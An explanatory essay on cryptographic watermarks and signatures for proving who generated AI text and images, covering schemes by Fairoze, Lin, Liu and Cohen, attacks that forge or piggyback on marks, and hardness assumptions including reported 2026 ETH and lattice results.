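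This assumption often fails in real text. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", nearly every attempt continues with "Rex". If "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the program stops after a set number of attempts and keeps the wrong bit, leaving error correction to repair it. The implementation can correct up to two wrong bits per signature.

To test whether the mark harms the writing, Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade 250 texts for each setting on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores were between 27 and 40 for all methods, including unmarked text, and no method clearly did better. But individual scores varied so much that a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

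### How long the text must be

The signatures in the implementation have 328 bits, or 360 with error correction. If each block of $\ell$ characters carries $\beta$ bits, a signature of $\lambda_c$ bits and its first block take up

$$\ell + \ell\,\frac{\lambda_c}{\beta}$$

characters. With $\beta = 2$, a block has to match two bits at once, which takes four attempts on average instead of two. The text is half as long but takes the same amount of work to generate.

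| Characters per block | Bits per block | Text for 328 bits | Text for 360 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2,640 characters | 2,896 characters |
| 16 | 1 | 5,264 characters | 5,776 characters |
| 32 | 2 | 5,280 characters | 5,792 characters |

At about six characters per English word, this is 440 to 970 words, or roughly 660 to 1,450 tokens at four characters per token. A hundred-word email is therefore too short to carry a signature. Fairoze and colleagues report about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks and 2,000 with 32-character blocks, so the formula is only a rough guide. In their tests, they prevented the model from stopping before the signature was complete.

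The text also has to stay almost unchanged. Each hash covers the current block and all earlier signature-carrying blocks, so a change in one block affects every bit after it. In the most compact setting with error correction, the signature takes 180 blocks. If Bob changes one letter in the ninetieth block, about half of the remaining 180 bits are wrong, but the code can correct only two blocks. A change in the first block immediately invalidates the signature.

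A long text can contain several signatures one after another, and detection needs only one of them intact. Detection is guaranteed to work if a passage twice as long as one signature survives unchanged, because any such passage contains a complete signature. In the most compact setting, that passage is nearly 1,000 words long.

### Only the first block is protected

Each hash covers the earlier blocks to prevent an attack that Fairoze and colleagues found on a simpler version. If each block is hashed independently, Bob can replace any block with different text that hashes to the same bit, which takes him about two attempts. When the hashes are linked, changing one block corrupts the bits from the blocks after it.

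However, Bob can still rewrite everything after the first block if he works from left to right. He reads the bits of $c$ from a genuine text, keeps its first 16 characters, and has his own model write hateful text block by block, discarding any block that hashes to the wrong bit. The company's program embeds bits the same way, and the method requires only the public string $r$. For 360 bits he needs about 720 short attempts, which take a small model a few minutes. The result contains the company's valid signature on the 16 characters he kept.

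This is consistent with the security proof, which counts a text as forged only if it shares no passage of $\ell$ characters with genuine output. Fairoze and colleagues write that a forgery would have to consist overwhelmingly of genuine text, but 16 genuine characters are enough for the scheme as described. They mention that this length can be increased. A longer first block would protect more text, but the thousands of characters that carry the signature would remain unprotected unless a further signature covered them.

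The scheme does better against false claims. If Alice marks a text with her key, Bob can't add his own signature without changing the words, because the words determine every bit that a checker reads. Choosing a different $r$ would give him random bits, which have practically no chance of forming a valid signature under his key. With a C2PA record, he would only have to replace the metadata.

### Signing a picture from the inside

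For pictures, Fairoze and colleagues describe two constructions in their later paper on robust watermarks. The simpler one hides the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. A colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The program halves every value, rounds down, and signs the resulting array. It then doubles the halved values again and adds one bit of the signature to each:

$$x' = 2\left\lfloor \frac{x}{2} \right\rfloor + \sigma_{\text{bit}}.$$

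A red value of 201, for example, becomes 100 when halved and rounded down. Doubling that and adding the signature bit gives 200 or 201. Halving the marked value the same way gives 100 again, so a checker can recover both the signed array and the signature from the picture alone. No value changes by more than 1, so the mark is invisible, and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, enough for any common signature. But any edit that changes even one halved value breaks the signature, and saving the picture as a JPEG changes many of them.

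The more ambitious construction is designed to survive such edits. It uses a *robust embedding*, a neural network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. (These embeddings describe pictures and have nothing to do with the prompt embedding.) Alice computes $e = \mathsf{Embed}(x)$, signs $e$ instead of the picture, and uses an ordinary image watermark to hide both the signature and $e$ in the picture:

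$$\sigma = \mathsf{Sign}(sk, e), \qquad x' = \mathsf{Encode}(x, \sigma \,\|\, e).$$

The signer can't sign the picture itself because adding the watermark changes it, so she signs an embedding $e$ of the picture and puts $e$ and the signature $\sigma$ in the watermark. A checker extracts $\sigma$ and $e$, verifies the signature, computes the embedding of the picture being checked and tests whether it is close to $e$. If someone has compressed the picture, the watermark should still be readable and the two embeddings should still be close.

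Fairoze and colleagues prove that, if the components work as intended, the watermark survives every edit that both the embedding and the ordinary watermark survive, and that forging it requires either forging a signature or finding two different pictures with similar embeddings.

### Embeddings that an attacker can steer

To frame Alice, Bob uses the same public watermarking program to copy $\sigma$ and $e$ from one of her pictures into a hateful picture. The signature is genuine, so he only has to make his picture's embedding resemble hers. Because the checker needs the embedding network, Bob has it too, and can calculate which small pixel changes move his picture's embedding toward hers.

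Fairoze and colleagues tried this on several leading embedding networks. They paired each picture in a collection with a heavily edited copy of itself and with an unrelated picture. A 20-step attack then altered the pixels to make the network rate copies as unrelated and unrelated pictures as copies. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of copies gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect network scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

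The best version of SSCD, a network made for finding copied images, scored 0.986 without an attack and 0.057 when the attack could change each colour value by up to 4 out of 255. Under that attack, it rated unrelated pictures as more alike than actual copies in about 94% of comparisons. DINOv2, which scored 0.990 without an attack, resisted noticeably better, but Fairoze and colleagues conclude that an attacker can efficiently break every network they tested.

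This was a standard attack, not one designed for a particular network, so real attackers could probably do better. Apple's NeuralHash, built in 2021 to recognise known images of child abuse, had the same problem outside the laboratory. Apple put the network on users' devices, and people soon found ways to make different images match.

Networks that were better at recognising copies also tended to be more resistant to the attack, which gives Fairoze and colleagues some hope for future models. But the correlation is weak, and a signature scheme needs a negligible chance of forgery. Even a network that failed only once in a thousand attempts would be useless, because Bob can test his attempts on his own computer until one works.

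### More bits than a watermark can hold

Even with a perfect embedding, the data has to fit in the image. TrustMark, an image watermark that Fairoze and colleagues consider, holds at most about 200 bits, and errors are significant at that length. The table below lists signatures with roughly 128-bit security. The last row is the smallest version of NIST's lattice-based standard, which should also resist quantum computers. The right-hand column shows how much text each signature would need at one bit per 16 characters, without error correction.

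| Signature | Size in bits | Text needed |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | 384 | about 1,000 words |
| ECDSA | 512 | about 1,400 words |
| RSA | 3,072 | about 8,200 words |
| ML-DSA | 19,360 | about 52,000 words |

The shortest of these signatures is nearly twice as long as TrustMark's limit, and the quantum-resistant one is almost a hundred times the limit. A text would have to be about as long as a short novel to carry the quantum-resistant signature.

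The embedding takes up even more room than most signatures. A list of 512 numbers, for example, takes 16,384 bits at ordinary precision and 4,096 after rounding each number to eight bits. The watermark would not need to carry the embedding if the network gave exactly the same output for every edited copy of a picture, but existing networks do so only for mild edits such as re-encoding.

Signatures can be shorter if they are less secure. Fairoze and colleagues consider 80 bits of security reasonable because attacking the embedding would still be far easier than breaking the signature. A BLS signature at that level could in principle have about 160 bits, which would fit into TrustMark but leave only 40 bits for the embedding.

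A more practical solution is to hide a short reference number in the picture and keep the signature and embedding in a database. Whoever runs the database can't forge Alice's signature but can delete it, and nobody can check the picture while the database is offline. C2PA's soft bindings work similarly. Fairoze and colleagues expect the weakness of the embeddings to be a bigger obstacle than capacity.

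### Forgery as distance from everything signed

A robust watermark has to accept edited copies, but these are forgeries under the standard definition of a signature. Lin and colleagues avoid this conflict by counting a text as a forgery only if it is far from every signed text.

To make this precise, they start from a test $\Phi$ that decides whether two texts are close. For every efficient attacker who has seen some marked texts and then outputs a text $\zeta$, they require, except with negligible probability, that

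$$\mathsf{Verify}(vk, \zeta) = \mathsf{true} \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = \mathsf{true} \text{ for some marked text } y \text{ the attacker saw}.$$

Here $vk$ is the verification key. The mark is robust if every text close to a marked one verifies, and unforgeable in the new sense if no other text verifies. Lin and colleagues call two texts close if they have the same length and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their bits.

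The image scheme has the same aim but relies on a neural network to measure closeness, and an attacker can find images for which the network gives the wrong result. Lin and colleagues replace the network with a *property-preserving hash*, a hash function $h$ with a procedure that decides from $h(y)$ and $h(\zeta)$ alone whether $y$ and $\zeta$ are close. The procedure can make mistakes, but nobody can efficiently find inputs that cause one, even with full knowledge of $h$.

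A *robust signature* is then an ordinary signature on such a hash:

$$\sigma = \big(h(y),\ \mathsf{Sign}(sk, h(y))\big).$$

To check a text $\zeta$ against $\sigma$, the checker verifies the signature on $h(y)$ and compares $h(y)$ with $h(\zeta)$. Suppose Bob finds a text that passes although it is far from everything Alice signed with that $\sigma$. He has then done one of two things that should be infeasible. If Alice never issued this $\sigma$, he has forged an ordinary signature. If she did, he has found a text that passes the hash comparison despite being far from hers.

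### Recovering the original text

The same tool can tell the checker what the original text was. The construction combines an error-correcting code with an ordinary hash, and works roughly like this small example with seven bits. Number the positions from 1 to 7, write down the positions that contain a 1, and combine these numbers with $\oplus$, bit by bit in binary. For $y = 1011001$, the positions are 1, 3, 4 and 7, and

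$$1 \oplus 3 \oplus 4 \oplus 7 = 1.$$

Alice signs this value, called a *syndrome*, together with an ordinary hash of $y$. Bob then changes the fifth bit, which gives $\zeta = 1011101$ with the syndrome 4. The checker computes $1 \oplus 4 = 5$, flips the fifth bit back and gets $y$, which the hash confirms. If Bob also changes the sixth bit, the checker gets $5 \oplus 6 = 3$ and flips the third bit by mistake. The result doesn't match the signed hash, so the checker rejects the text.

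Longer codes can correct many errors, but the signature grows with the number of changes it tolerates. Since it has to contain enough information to identify the changed bits, it needs at least a share

$$H(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$$

of the text's length. For changes to 5% of the bits, this is 29%, and known efficient codes need more. The tolerance for edits therefore makes the problem of space much worse.

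### A chain of signed blocks

Lin and colleagues turn robust signatures into a watermark by dividing the text into long blocks, each carrying the signature of the block before it. They can hide the signatures with the method of Fairoze and colleagues or with the pseudorandom codes that some image watermarks use.

This largely solves the problem of the unprotected text, because a later signature covers the words that carry an earlier one. In a verified passage of ten blocks, the first nine must be close to nine consecutive blocks of a genuine text. Bob can still write the tenth himself and hide the ninth block's signature in it.

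With the hiding method of Fairoze and colleagues, everyone can have the full verification key and the mark is provably robust, but only to very few changes. If every 16 characters (128 bits) carry one bit, a block can hold a signature of less than 1% of its length. By the formula for $H(\delta)$, the guarantee then covers at most about one changed bit in 1,500, or roughly one changed letter in every 80 words. The first 16 characters of each signature-carrying block must also stay unchanged.

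Pseudorandom codes can carry far more, so this version tolerates changes to a constant share of the bits. But its robustness is proved only against attackers who don't have the decoding key. If the company publishes that key, Bob may find it easier to remove the mark, but he still can't forge one, because only the robust signature protects against forgery. With Gumbel-max, publishing the key allows perfect forgeries. The protection against forgery also holds when the model has little choice of words, although the mark may then be impossible to read.

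Both versions handle only substitutions. If Bob deletes one word, the later text in the block moves forward, and a position-by-position comparison shows differences nearly everywhere. The verifier tries every starting point, so two untouched neighbouring blocks elsewhere can still verify, but removing a word from every block would defeat the scheme. Lin and colleagues believe signatures robust to insertions and deletions are achievable.

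Their approach is harder to apply to pictures, because counting changed bits is a poor measure of how similar two pictures look. Brightness values of 127 and 128 look the same, but their binary forms, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in all eight bits. Property-preserving hashes for ordinary numerical distance exist under a newly proposed assumption, but Lin and colleagues warn that they may be impractical for values up to 256.

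The paper is theoretical and reports no implementation. Milis and colleagues judge that no cryptographic watermark for text is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

### When "not" becomes "now"

Suppose Alice's marked text contains the sentence "The bridge is not safe", and Bob changes "not" to "now". In the usual computer encoding, "t" and "w" differ in two bits, so in a block of 1,000 characters he has changed 0.025% of the bits. Robust signatures are supposed to tolerate typing errors, so any useful one must also accept a change this small. Bob's version still verifies, and the mark now helps attribute to Alice the opposite of what she published. Milis and colleagues call such edits "piggyback" attacks.

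The new definition doesn't count this as a forgery, because the edited text is close to a genuine one. A stricter limit on changed bits would not help much, since changing two bits can reverse the meaning. But the checker can run the recovery procedure, which returns "The bridge is not safe". Someone who sees both versions can decide whether the published sentence is still Alice's. Lin and colleagues prove that Bob can't make the procedure return a passage that the key holder never generated.

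Recovery also shows which part of a text the attribution covers. A text verifies if any sufficiently long part of it does, so Bob can surround a genuine passage with paragraphs of his own. The recovered text contains only the genuine passage, without the last block of the chain. A detector that outputs only yes or no doesn't provide this information, so a court should always ask for the recovered passage.

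The signature scheme of Fairoze and colleagues has no recovery procedure. Bob's edit would normally destroy the signature it falls in, but if the text contains another intact signature, the detector still classifies the whole text as watermarked.

### Detectors that are hard to reverse

Some researchers use "unforgeable" in a weaker sense. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, train one small neural network to place a mark and another to detect it. The marking network uses a candidate token and the four before it to determine whether to make that token more likely. The detection network classifies the whole text as marked or unmarked. The company publishes only the detection network, and Bob is supposed to be unable to work out from it which tokens the marking network makes more likely.

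The mark fits in far less text than a signature does. On texts of about 200 tokens, the detector achieved F1 scores of 97.5% to 99.8%, a measure that accounts for both missed marks and false alarms. Marking added about one millisecond per token.

Liu and colleagues tested unforgeability by trying two attacks. One used the public detector to train a copy of the marking network, and the other looked for unusual word frequencies in marked text. When the marking network considered enough preceding tokens, the copy did no better than guessing and the frequency analysis failed completely. These results don't prove that no better attack exists.

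Bob doesn't need to learn the marking rule to get a text past the detector. The detector wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of human-written texts, depending on the model and dataset, so he could run it on a few hundred or a thousand ordinary texts and expect at least one to pass. He could also edit a text step by step while watching the network's internal score, much as attackers did with a detector's p-values in tests by Milis and colleagues. A signature check gives him no such partial feedback, and a random text would pass it with negligible probability.

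### Whose signature it is

Fairoze et al. and Liu et al. both assume that the company running the model places the mark, so a valid mark identifies the company but not the customer who wrote the prompt.

Alice could instead sign with her own key. She can run the marking program on her own computer. Fairoze and colleagues point out that an outsider can mark even a private model's output if the company's interface returns a list of likely next tokens. This would be slow and expensive because it takes at least one request per token, but it would put Alice's signature into the text without the company's help.

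Signing with Alice's own key works less well for pictures, because both image constructions add the mark after the picture is finished. Bob can take Alice's picture and either replace its lowest bits with his own signature or sign its embedding and add a new watermark. Like a C2PA record, such a mark identifies someone who signed the picture, but not necessarily the person who generated it.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a watermark that lets a company trace text to individual customers. In the paper's example, someone uses a chatbot for romance scams, and knowing that AI wrote the messages doesn't help to stop the scammer unless the company can also identify the account.

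Cohen and colleagues embed a customer number in each text. For each binary digit of the number, the company has one secret key for 0 and another for 1, and it marks the text with the keys that match the customer's digits. For 180 million customers, 28 digits and 56 keys are enough. Giving each customer a separate key would also work, but the company would have to test 180 million keys for every text.

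Several customers might mix their outputs to confuse the tracing. Cohen and colleagues counter this with *fingerprinting codes*. Film distributors could use such codes to trace leaked preview copies even if reviewers combine scenes from several copies. If the number of colluders stays within a chosen limit, the company can identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent customer. Tracing requires much more text than detecting that the company's model wrote something.

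But detection uses the secret keys, so a court has to trust the company, which could mark a text with any customer's number.

| Scheme | Who can check | Whom the mark identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Signature in text (Fairoze and colleagues) | Anyone | The key holder, normally the company |
| Signature or signed embedding in a picture (Fairoze and colleagues) | Anyone | Whoever signed the picture |
| Chain of robust signatures (Lin and colleagues) | Anyone with the verification key | The key holder, either the company or the user |
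| Learned detector (Liu and colleagues) | Anyone | The company, without a proof |
| Customer numbers (Cohen and colleagues) | The company | One or more customer accounts |

None of these marks fixes the prompt, the seed or the settings. Even the recovery procedure returns only the output. A company could add this information without making the text any longer, by signing the first block together with Alice's public key $pk_A$ and her commitment $C$ to the generation parameters:

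$$\sigma = \mathsf{Sign}\big(sk,\ H_1(r \,\|\, t \,\|\, pk_A \,\|\, C)\big).$$

To make a claim, Alice would supply $pk_A$ and $C$ and prove with a fresh signature that the key is hers. Bob couldn't substitute his own key, because the company's signature would no longer verify. But anyone without these two values couldn't detect the mark, so the company would need a second, general mark for people who only want to know whether its model wrote the text.

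## The hardness assumptions and what would break them

A signature hidden in a text or attached to a file becomes worthless if someone breaks the signature scheme. Nobody has proved that any such scheme is unbreakable. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking the scheme would also solve another problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. In late 2026, AI systems made progress on several of these problems.

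### What a reduction proves

A proof of this kind is called a *reduction*. Leslie Lamport's signature scheme from 1979 gives a simple example. It needs only a *one-way function* $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. For every efficient attacker $\mathcal{A}$ and a random input $x$ of $\lambda$ bits,

$$\Pr\big[f(\mathcal{A}(f(x))) = f(x)\big] = \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Suppose Alice wants to sign a 256-bit hash of her record. For each bit position, she picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes $f$ of each secret as her public key. To sign, she reveals the secret at each position that matches the hash's bit. Anyone can apply $f$ to the revealed secrets and compare the results with her public key. She can safely use the key only once, because a second signature would reveal more secrets, which Bob could combine into a forgery.

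Suppose Bob can forge such signatures with probability $\varepsilon$, and Carol wants to invert $f$ on some value $y$. Carol makes a key as Alice would, but puts $y$ in one of the 512 places, chosen at random. Bob can't tell which. He asks for a signature on one message and forges one on another. The two messages differ in at least one position, and to forge the signature there he has to reveal a secret he hasn't seen. With probability at least 1/512, this is the secret behind $y$, so Carol succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon/512$. If nobody can invert $f$ with probability above $2^{-128}$, Bob's chance of forging a signature is at most $2^{-119}$.

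The reduction doesn't prove that $f$ is one-way. It also allows forgeries to exist, since Bob could find all the secrets with unlimited computing power. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction for watermarks. The usual guarantee against false alarms is statistical, and typically holds even against unlimited computing power if the writer acts independently of the keys. Unforgeability can be only computational, meaning that forged texts exist but no efficient attacker can find them. A broken signature scheme would therefore let Bob frame Alice, but it wouldn't make the detector flag more texts by people who have never seen her work.

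### From one-way functions to idealised hash functions

The weakest of the assumptions is that one-way functions exist. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. Without one-way functions, no signature scheme can be secure, because key generation turns random bits into a public key, and anyone who could invert that process would obtain a working private key.

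If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Whether P ≠ NP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that signatures are secure, because a problem can be hard in rare cases but easy for the random keys people use.

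Collision resistance is a stronger assumption than one-wayness. Anyone who could invert a hash function that shortens its input considerably could hash a random $x$, invert the result, and probably get a different input with the same hash. Collision resistance therefore implies one-wayness. Daniel Simon showed in 1998 that the usual construction methods cannot produce collision resistance from an arbitrary one-way function.

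Short, fast signatures are secure only if particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. For RSA, the problem is factoring large numbers. For ECDSA and Ed25519, it is computing discrete logarithms, which means finding $x$ from $g$ and $g^x$. For ML-DSA, it is finding short vectors in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The mathematical structure that makes these schemes efficient also gives attackers more ways to try to break them.

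Many proofs go further and treat a hash function as if its outputs were truly random. No real function fully meets this ideal. A real function might still provide correlation intractability, which follows from the ideal and which the identity-bound seed needs.

| Method | Hardness assumption | Also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Record signed with RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519 | Factoring or discrete logarithms, and a secure hash function | Correct certificates |
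| Record signed with ML-DSA | Lattice problems, and usually an idealised hash function | Correct certificates |
| Commitment to a prompt | Collision resistance for binding, an idealised hash function for hiding | A long random salt |
| Gumbel-max watermark | A pseudorandom function, which any one-way function can provide | Trust in the key holder |
| NoisePrints | An idealised hash function | Correlation between picture and noise |
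| Identity-bound seed | Collision resistance across identifiers and correlation intractability | The distribution of similarity scores |
| Signature spelled out in text | A signature scheme and an idealised hash function | Enough choice of words |
| Chain of robust signatures | A signature scheme and a property-preserving hash | A good measure of closeness |
| Signature on an image embedding | A signature scheme | An embedding that nobody can steer |

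### Why image similarity is different

Lee and colleagues point out that image generation is not a cryptographic one-way function. They assume that a slight change to the starting noise changes the picture only slightly, whereas changing one bit of a hash function's input produces an unrelated output. If Bob could choose his starting noise freely, he could adjust it slightly, keep the change if the picture moved closer to Alice's, and repeat. The hash function in the identity-bound seed prevents this.

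However, the adjudicator can't use the hash function to work out how rare a chance match is. That depends on the similarity scores, and no assumption about them is as well established as the hash function's collision resistance. SHA-3 is a fixed function that the US standards agency chose after a five-year public competition. Anyone who finds a collision can publish the two inputs, and everyone else can check them quickly. For similarity, there is no agreed definition of when two pictures are the same. An assumption about it would also have to hold for every prompt and every new model, so it could fail on a prompt that nobody has tried yet.

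There is also no reduction showing that finding a prompt with too many near copies would let someone factor numbers or solve any other famous problem. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), gives two reasons beyond personal opinion for believing that P ≠ NP. Many people have tried without success to solve the hard problems efficiently, and a fast solution to one of them would solve every problem in NP. Hash functions have mainly the first kind of support. Image similarity scores have very little of either, because the evidence consists of tests on a few models and hundreds of prompts.

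### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Years of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm for a problem do not prove that none exists, even if the problem is famous. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed constant $c > 0$. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove assumptions such as the strong version of ETH.

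OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH in October 2026, and the strong version fell with it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies had computer-checked proofs. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

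$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \; 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero, so for large enough $n$ the exponent falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$.

This matters for cryptography because Bob can write the inversion of any hash function as a 3-SAT problem. A computer evaluates the function with a circuit of simple gates. Bob introduces a variable for each gate, adds a few conditions that force the variable to equal the gate's output, and fixes the final outputs to the value he wants to invert. Any solution gives him a suitable input. If the function has $\lambda$ input bits and at most $C\lambda$ gates for some constant $C$, the problem has roughly $C\lambda$ variables, and inverting the function takes

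$$2^{O\left(C\lambda \log\log \lambda / \sqrt{\log \lambda}\right)} = 2^{o(\lambda)}$$

steps. No function with linear-size circuits can therefore need $2^{c\lambda}$ steps to invert. This rules out full exponential security for some very fast designs, such as one that Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Fortnow also passes on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that extends the result to anything a standard theoretical computer, the multitape Turing machine, can check in linear time.

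The attack still takes far more than polynomial time, so such functions can remain one-way in the ordinary sense. For a function with $\lambda^2$ gates, the formula gives a longer running time than trying every input would take.

SHA-3 also has a fixed size, so a statement about ever larger inputs doesn't directly apply to it. Its core has 24 rounds with 1,600 AND gates each, which gives at least 38,400 variables. If the constant hidden in the running-time formula is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the algorithm needs about $2^{38{,}700}$ steps. Trying random inputs until one hashes to a given 256-bit value takes only about $2^{256}$ attempts.

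Even for 3-SAT, the new algorithm has no practical use. The previous record, listed in *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, was about $1.307^n$, or $2^{0.386n}$. With the same constant, the new algorithm becomes faster only above $2^{558}$ variables, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Other researchers have since found simpler refutations, including an elementary one that Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). But Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the method practical solvers already use.

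### Quantum computers and the new standards

A large quantum computer would threaten signatures much more directly. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so Bob could compute Alice's private key from her public key if she used RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519. Quantum computers would weaken hash functions much less. Lov Grover's quantum search finds one input among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, so inverting a 256-bit hash would still take about $2^{128}$ steps.

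The US standards agency therefore published post-quantum signature standards in 2024, including ML-DSA, which uses lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind behind ML-DSA. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how the news had already leaked. The cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title as a commitment, so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash, which a secret random salt would have prevented.

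ML-DSA's lattices consist of $k$ structured components of degree $n$. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the running time of the attack as roughly

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

The group estimates that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, so older attacks require much less computation. The factor $n^{\log n}$ is only $256^8 = 2^{64}$ when $n = 256$, but the number of components also appears in the exponent, and the formula omits other large parts of the computation. The algorithm gains its advantage as $n$ grows, whereas ML-DSA reaches higher security levels by increasing $k$ and keeping $n$ at 256.

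Experts differ in how much this worries them. Aaronson at first concluded that these structured lattice problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After the paper appeared, he added that its effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on $k$ (quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises ML-DSA users to do nothing for now. The CIRG group expects improved attacks soon and recommends using high security levels, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing software so that a scheme is easy to replace. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of ETH and need no quantum computer, but these are only slightly subexponential.

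Somewhat reassuringly, Anthropic's same research found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Failed attempts by capable AI systems are useful evidence if the companies disclose what they tried and how hard they tried, as the CIRG group asks.

### Weaknesses without a name

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first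 half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

US agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from that day. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a notice with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies left open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics of elliptic curves, on which ECDSA and Ed25519 depend, so anyone who signs pictures with these schemes can't tell whether they are affected.

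The hash functions behind identity-bound seeds are probably safe from these findings. ML-DSA hashes messages with a function that has the same core as SHA3-256, so a serious weakness in that core would also affect ML-DSA. The companies say their findings don't affect ML-DSA.

### Proofs that have to last for decades

In many countries, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so Alice's heirs may still need her proof in 2100. Suppose somebody breaks her signature scheme in 2045. Bob can then compute her private key and sign a record, dated 2026, that names her as the author of a hateful picture. His forgery looks exactly like a genuine old record. If the time-stamping authority's scheme is also broken, he can backdate his own claim to her picture so that it predates hers.

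Alice can prevent this by renewing her time stamp before the old scheme falls. In 2026 she has an authority stamp her record $R$ and signature $\sigma$, which gives her a stamp $\tau_1$. In 2035 she gets a second stamp that uses a new signature scheme and a new hash function $H_2$:

$$\tau_2 = \mathsf{Stamp}_2\big(H_2(R, \sigma, \tau_1)\big).$$

A judge in 2050 first checks $\tau_2$, which shows that all three items existed in 2035. If nobody could forge the old signatures then, $\tau_1$ is genuine, so the record existed in 2026. Alice has to get another timestamp before the second scheme becomes weak. She should stamp the complete record each time, because a stamp on its old hash would be useless once someone could find another record with the same hash.

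Knowing when to renew is difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses have always existed, and they are not publishing exact discovery dates. Even if the companies name the algorithms later, a court may not know when someone else first became able to forge signatures. Alice should get a second stamp based on different mathematics now instead of waiting for a public break. A hash tree whose root appeared in a printed newspaper is even better evidence, because its date doesn't depend on any signature.

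The security of hash-based signatures also doesn't depend on the number-theoretic or lattice problems. Alice could generate thousands of Lamport keys and publish only the root of a hash tree over them. Each signature would include one public key and its path to the root. She would have to remember which keys she had used, and restoring an old backup could make her use one twice. SLH-DSA removes this danger by choosing from an enormous number of keys. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, which is small compared with a picture file but far too large for a watermark.

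Moving C2PA to post-quantum algorithms requires new keys for Alice and for the authorities that sign her certificate and her time stamps. If she signs with ML-DSA but the certificate authority still uses ECDSA, Bob can break the authority's key with a quantum computer and issue himself a certificate in her name. Validators also have to support the new algorithms, and cameras with signing keys in old hardware may never be able to switch. Ryan reports that some systems have begun to use ML-DSA for signing certificates.

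During the transition, a signer could attach both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature. This protects Alice as long as either scheme remains unbroken, but only if the validator requires both signatures. If one valid signature were enough, Bob could break the weaker scheme and leave the other signature out.

### Seeds that outlive a signature scheme

An identity-bound seed does not depend on RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. Even if all of them are broken, Bob still can't find parameters under his own identifier that produce Alice's picture. Dates also matter less, because an identifier he registers in 2045, or backdates to 2020, gives him no better chance than any other.

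Collisions in the hash function would let two cooperating people prepare one picture that both could claim, but they would not be enough for Bob to claim a picture that Alice has already made. To do that, he needs an input that leads to her seed or to another seed with a matching picture. Attacks of that kind have historically been much harder. Researchers found collisions in the hash function MD5 in 2004, but five years later the best attack for finding an input with a given output still took about $2^{123}$ steps.

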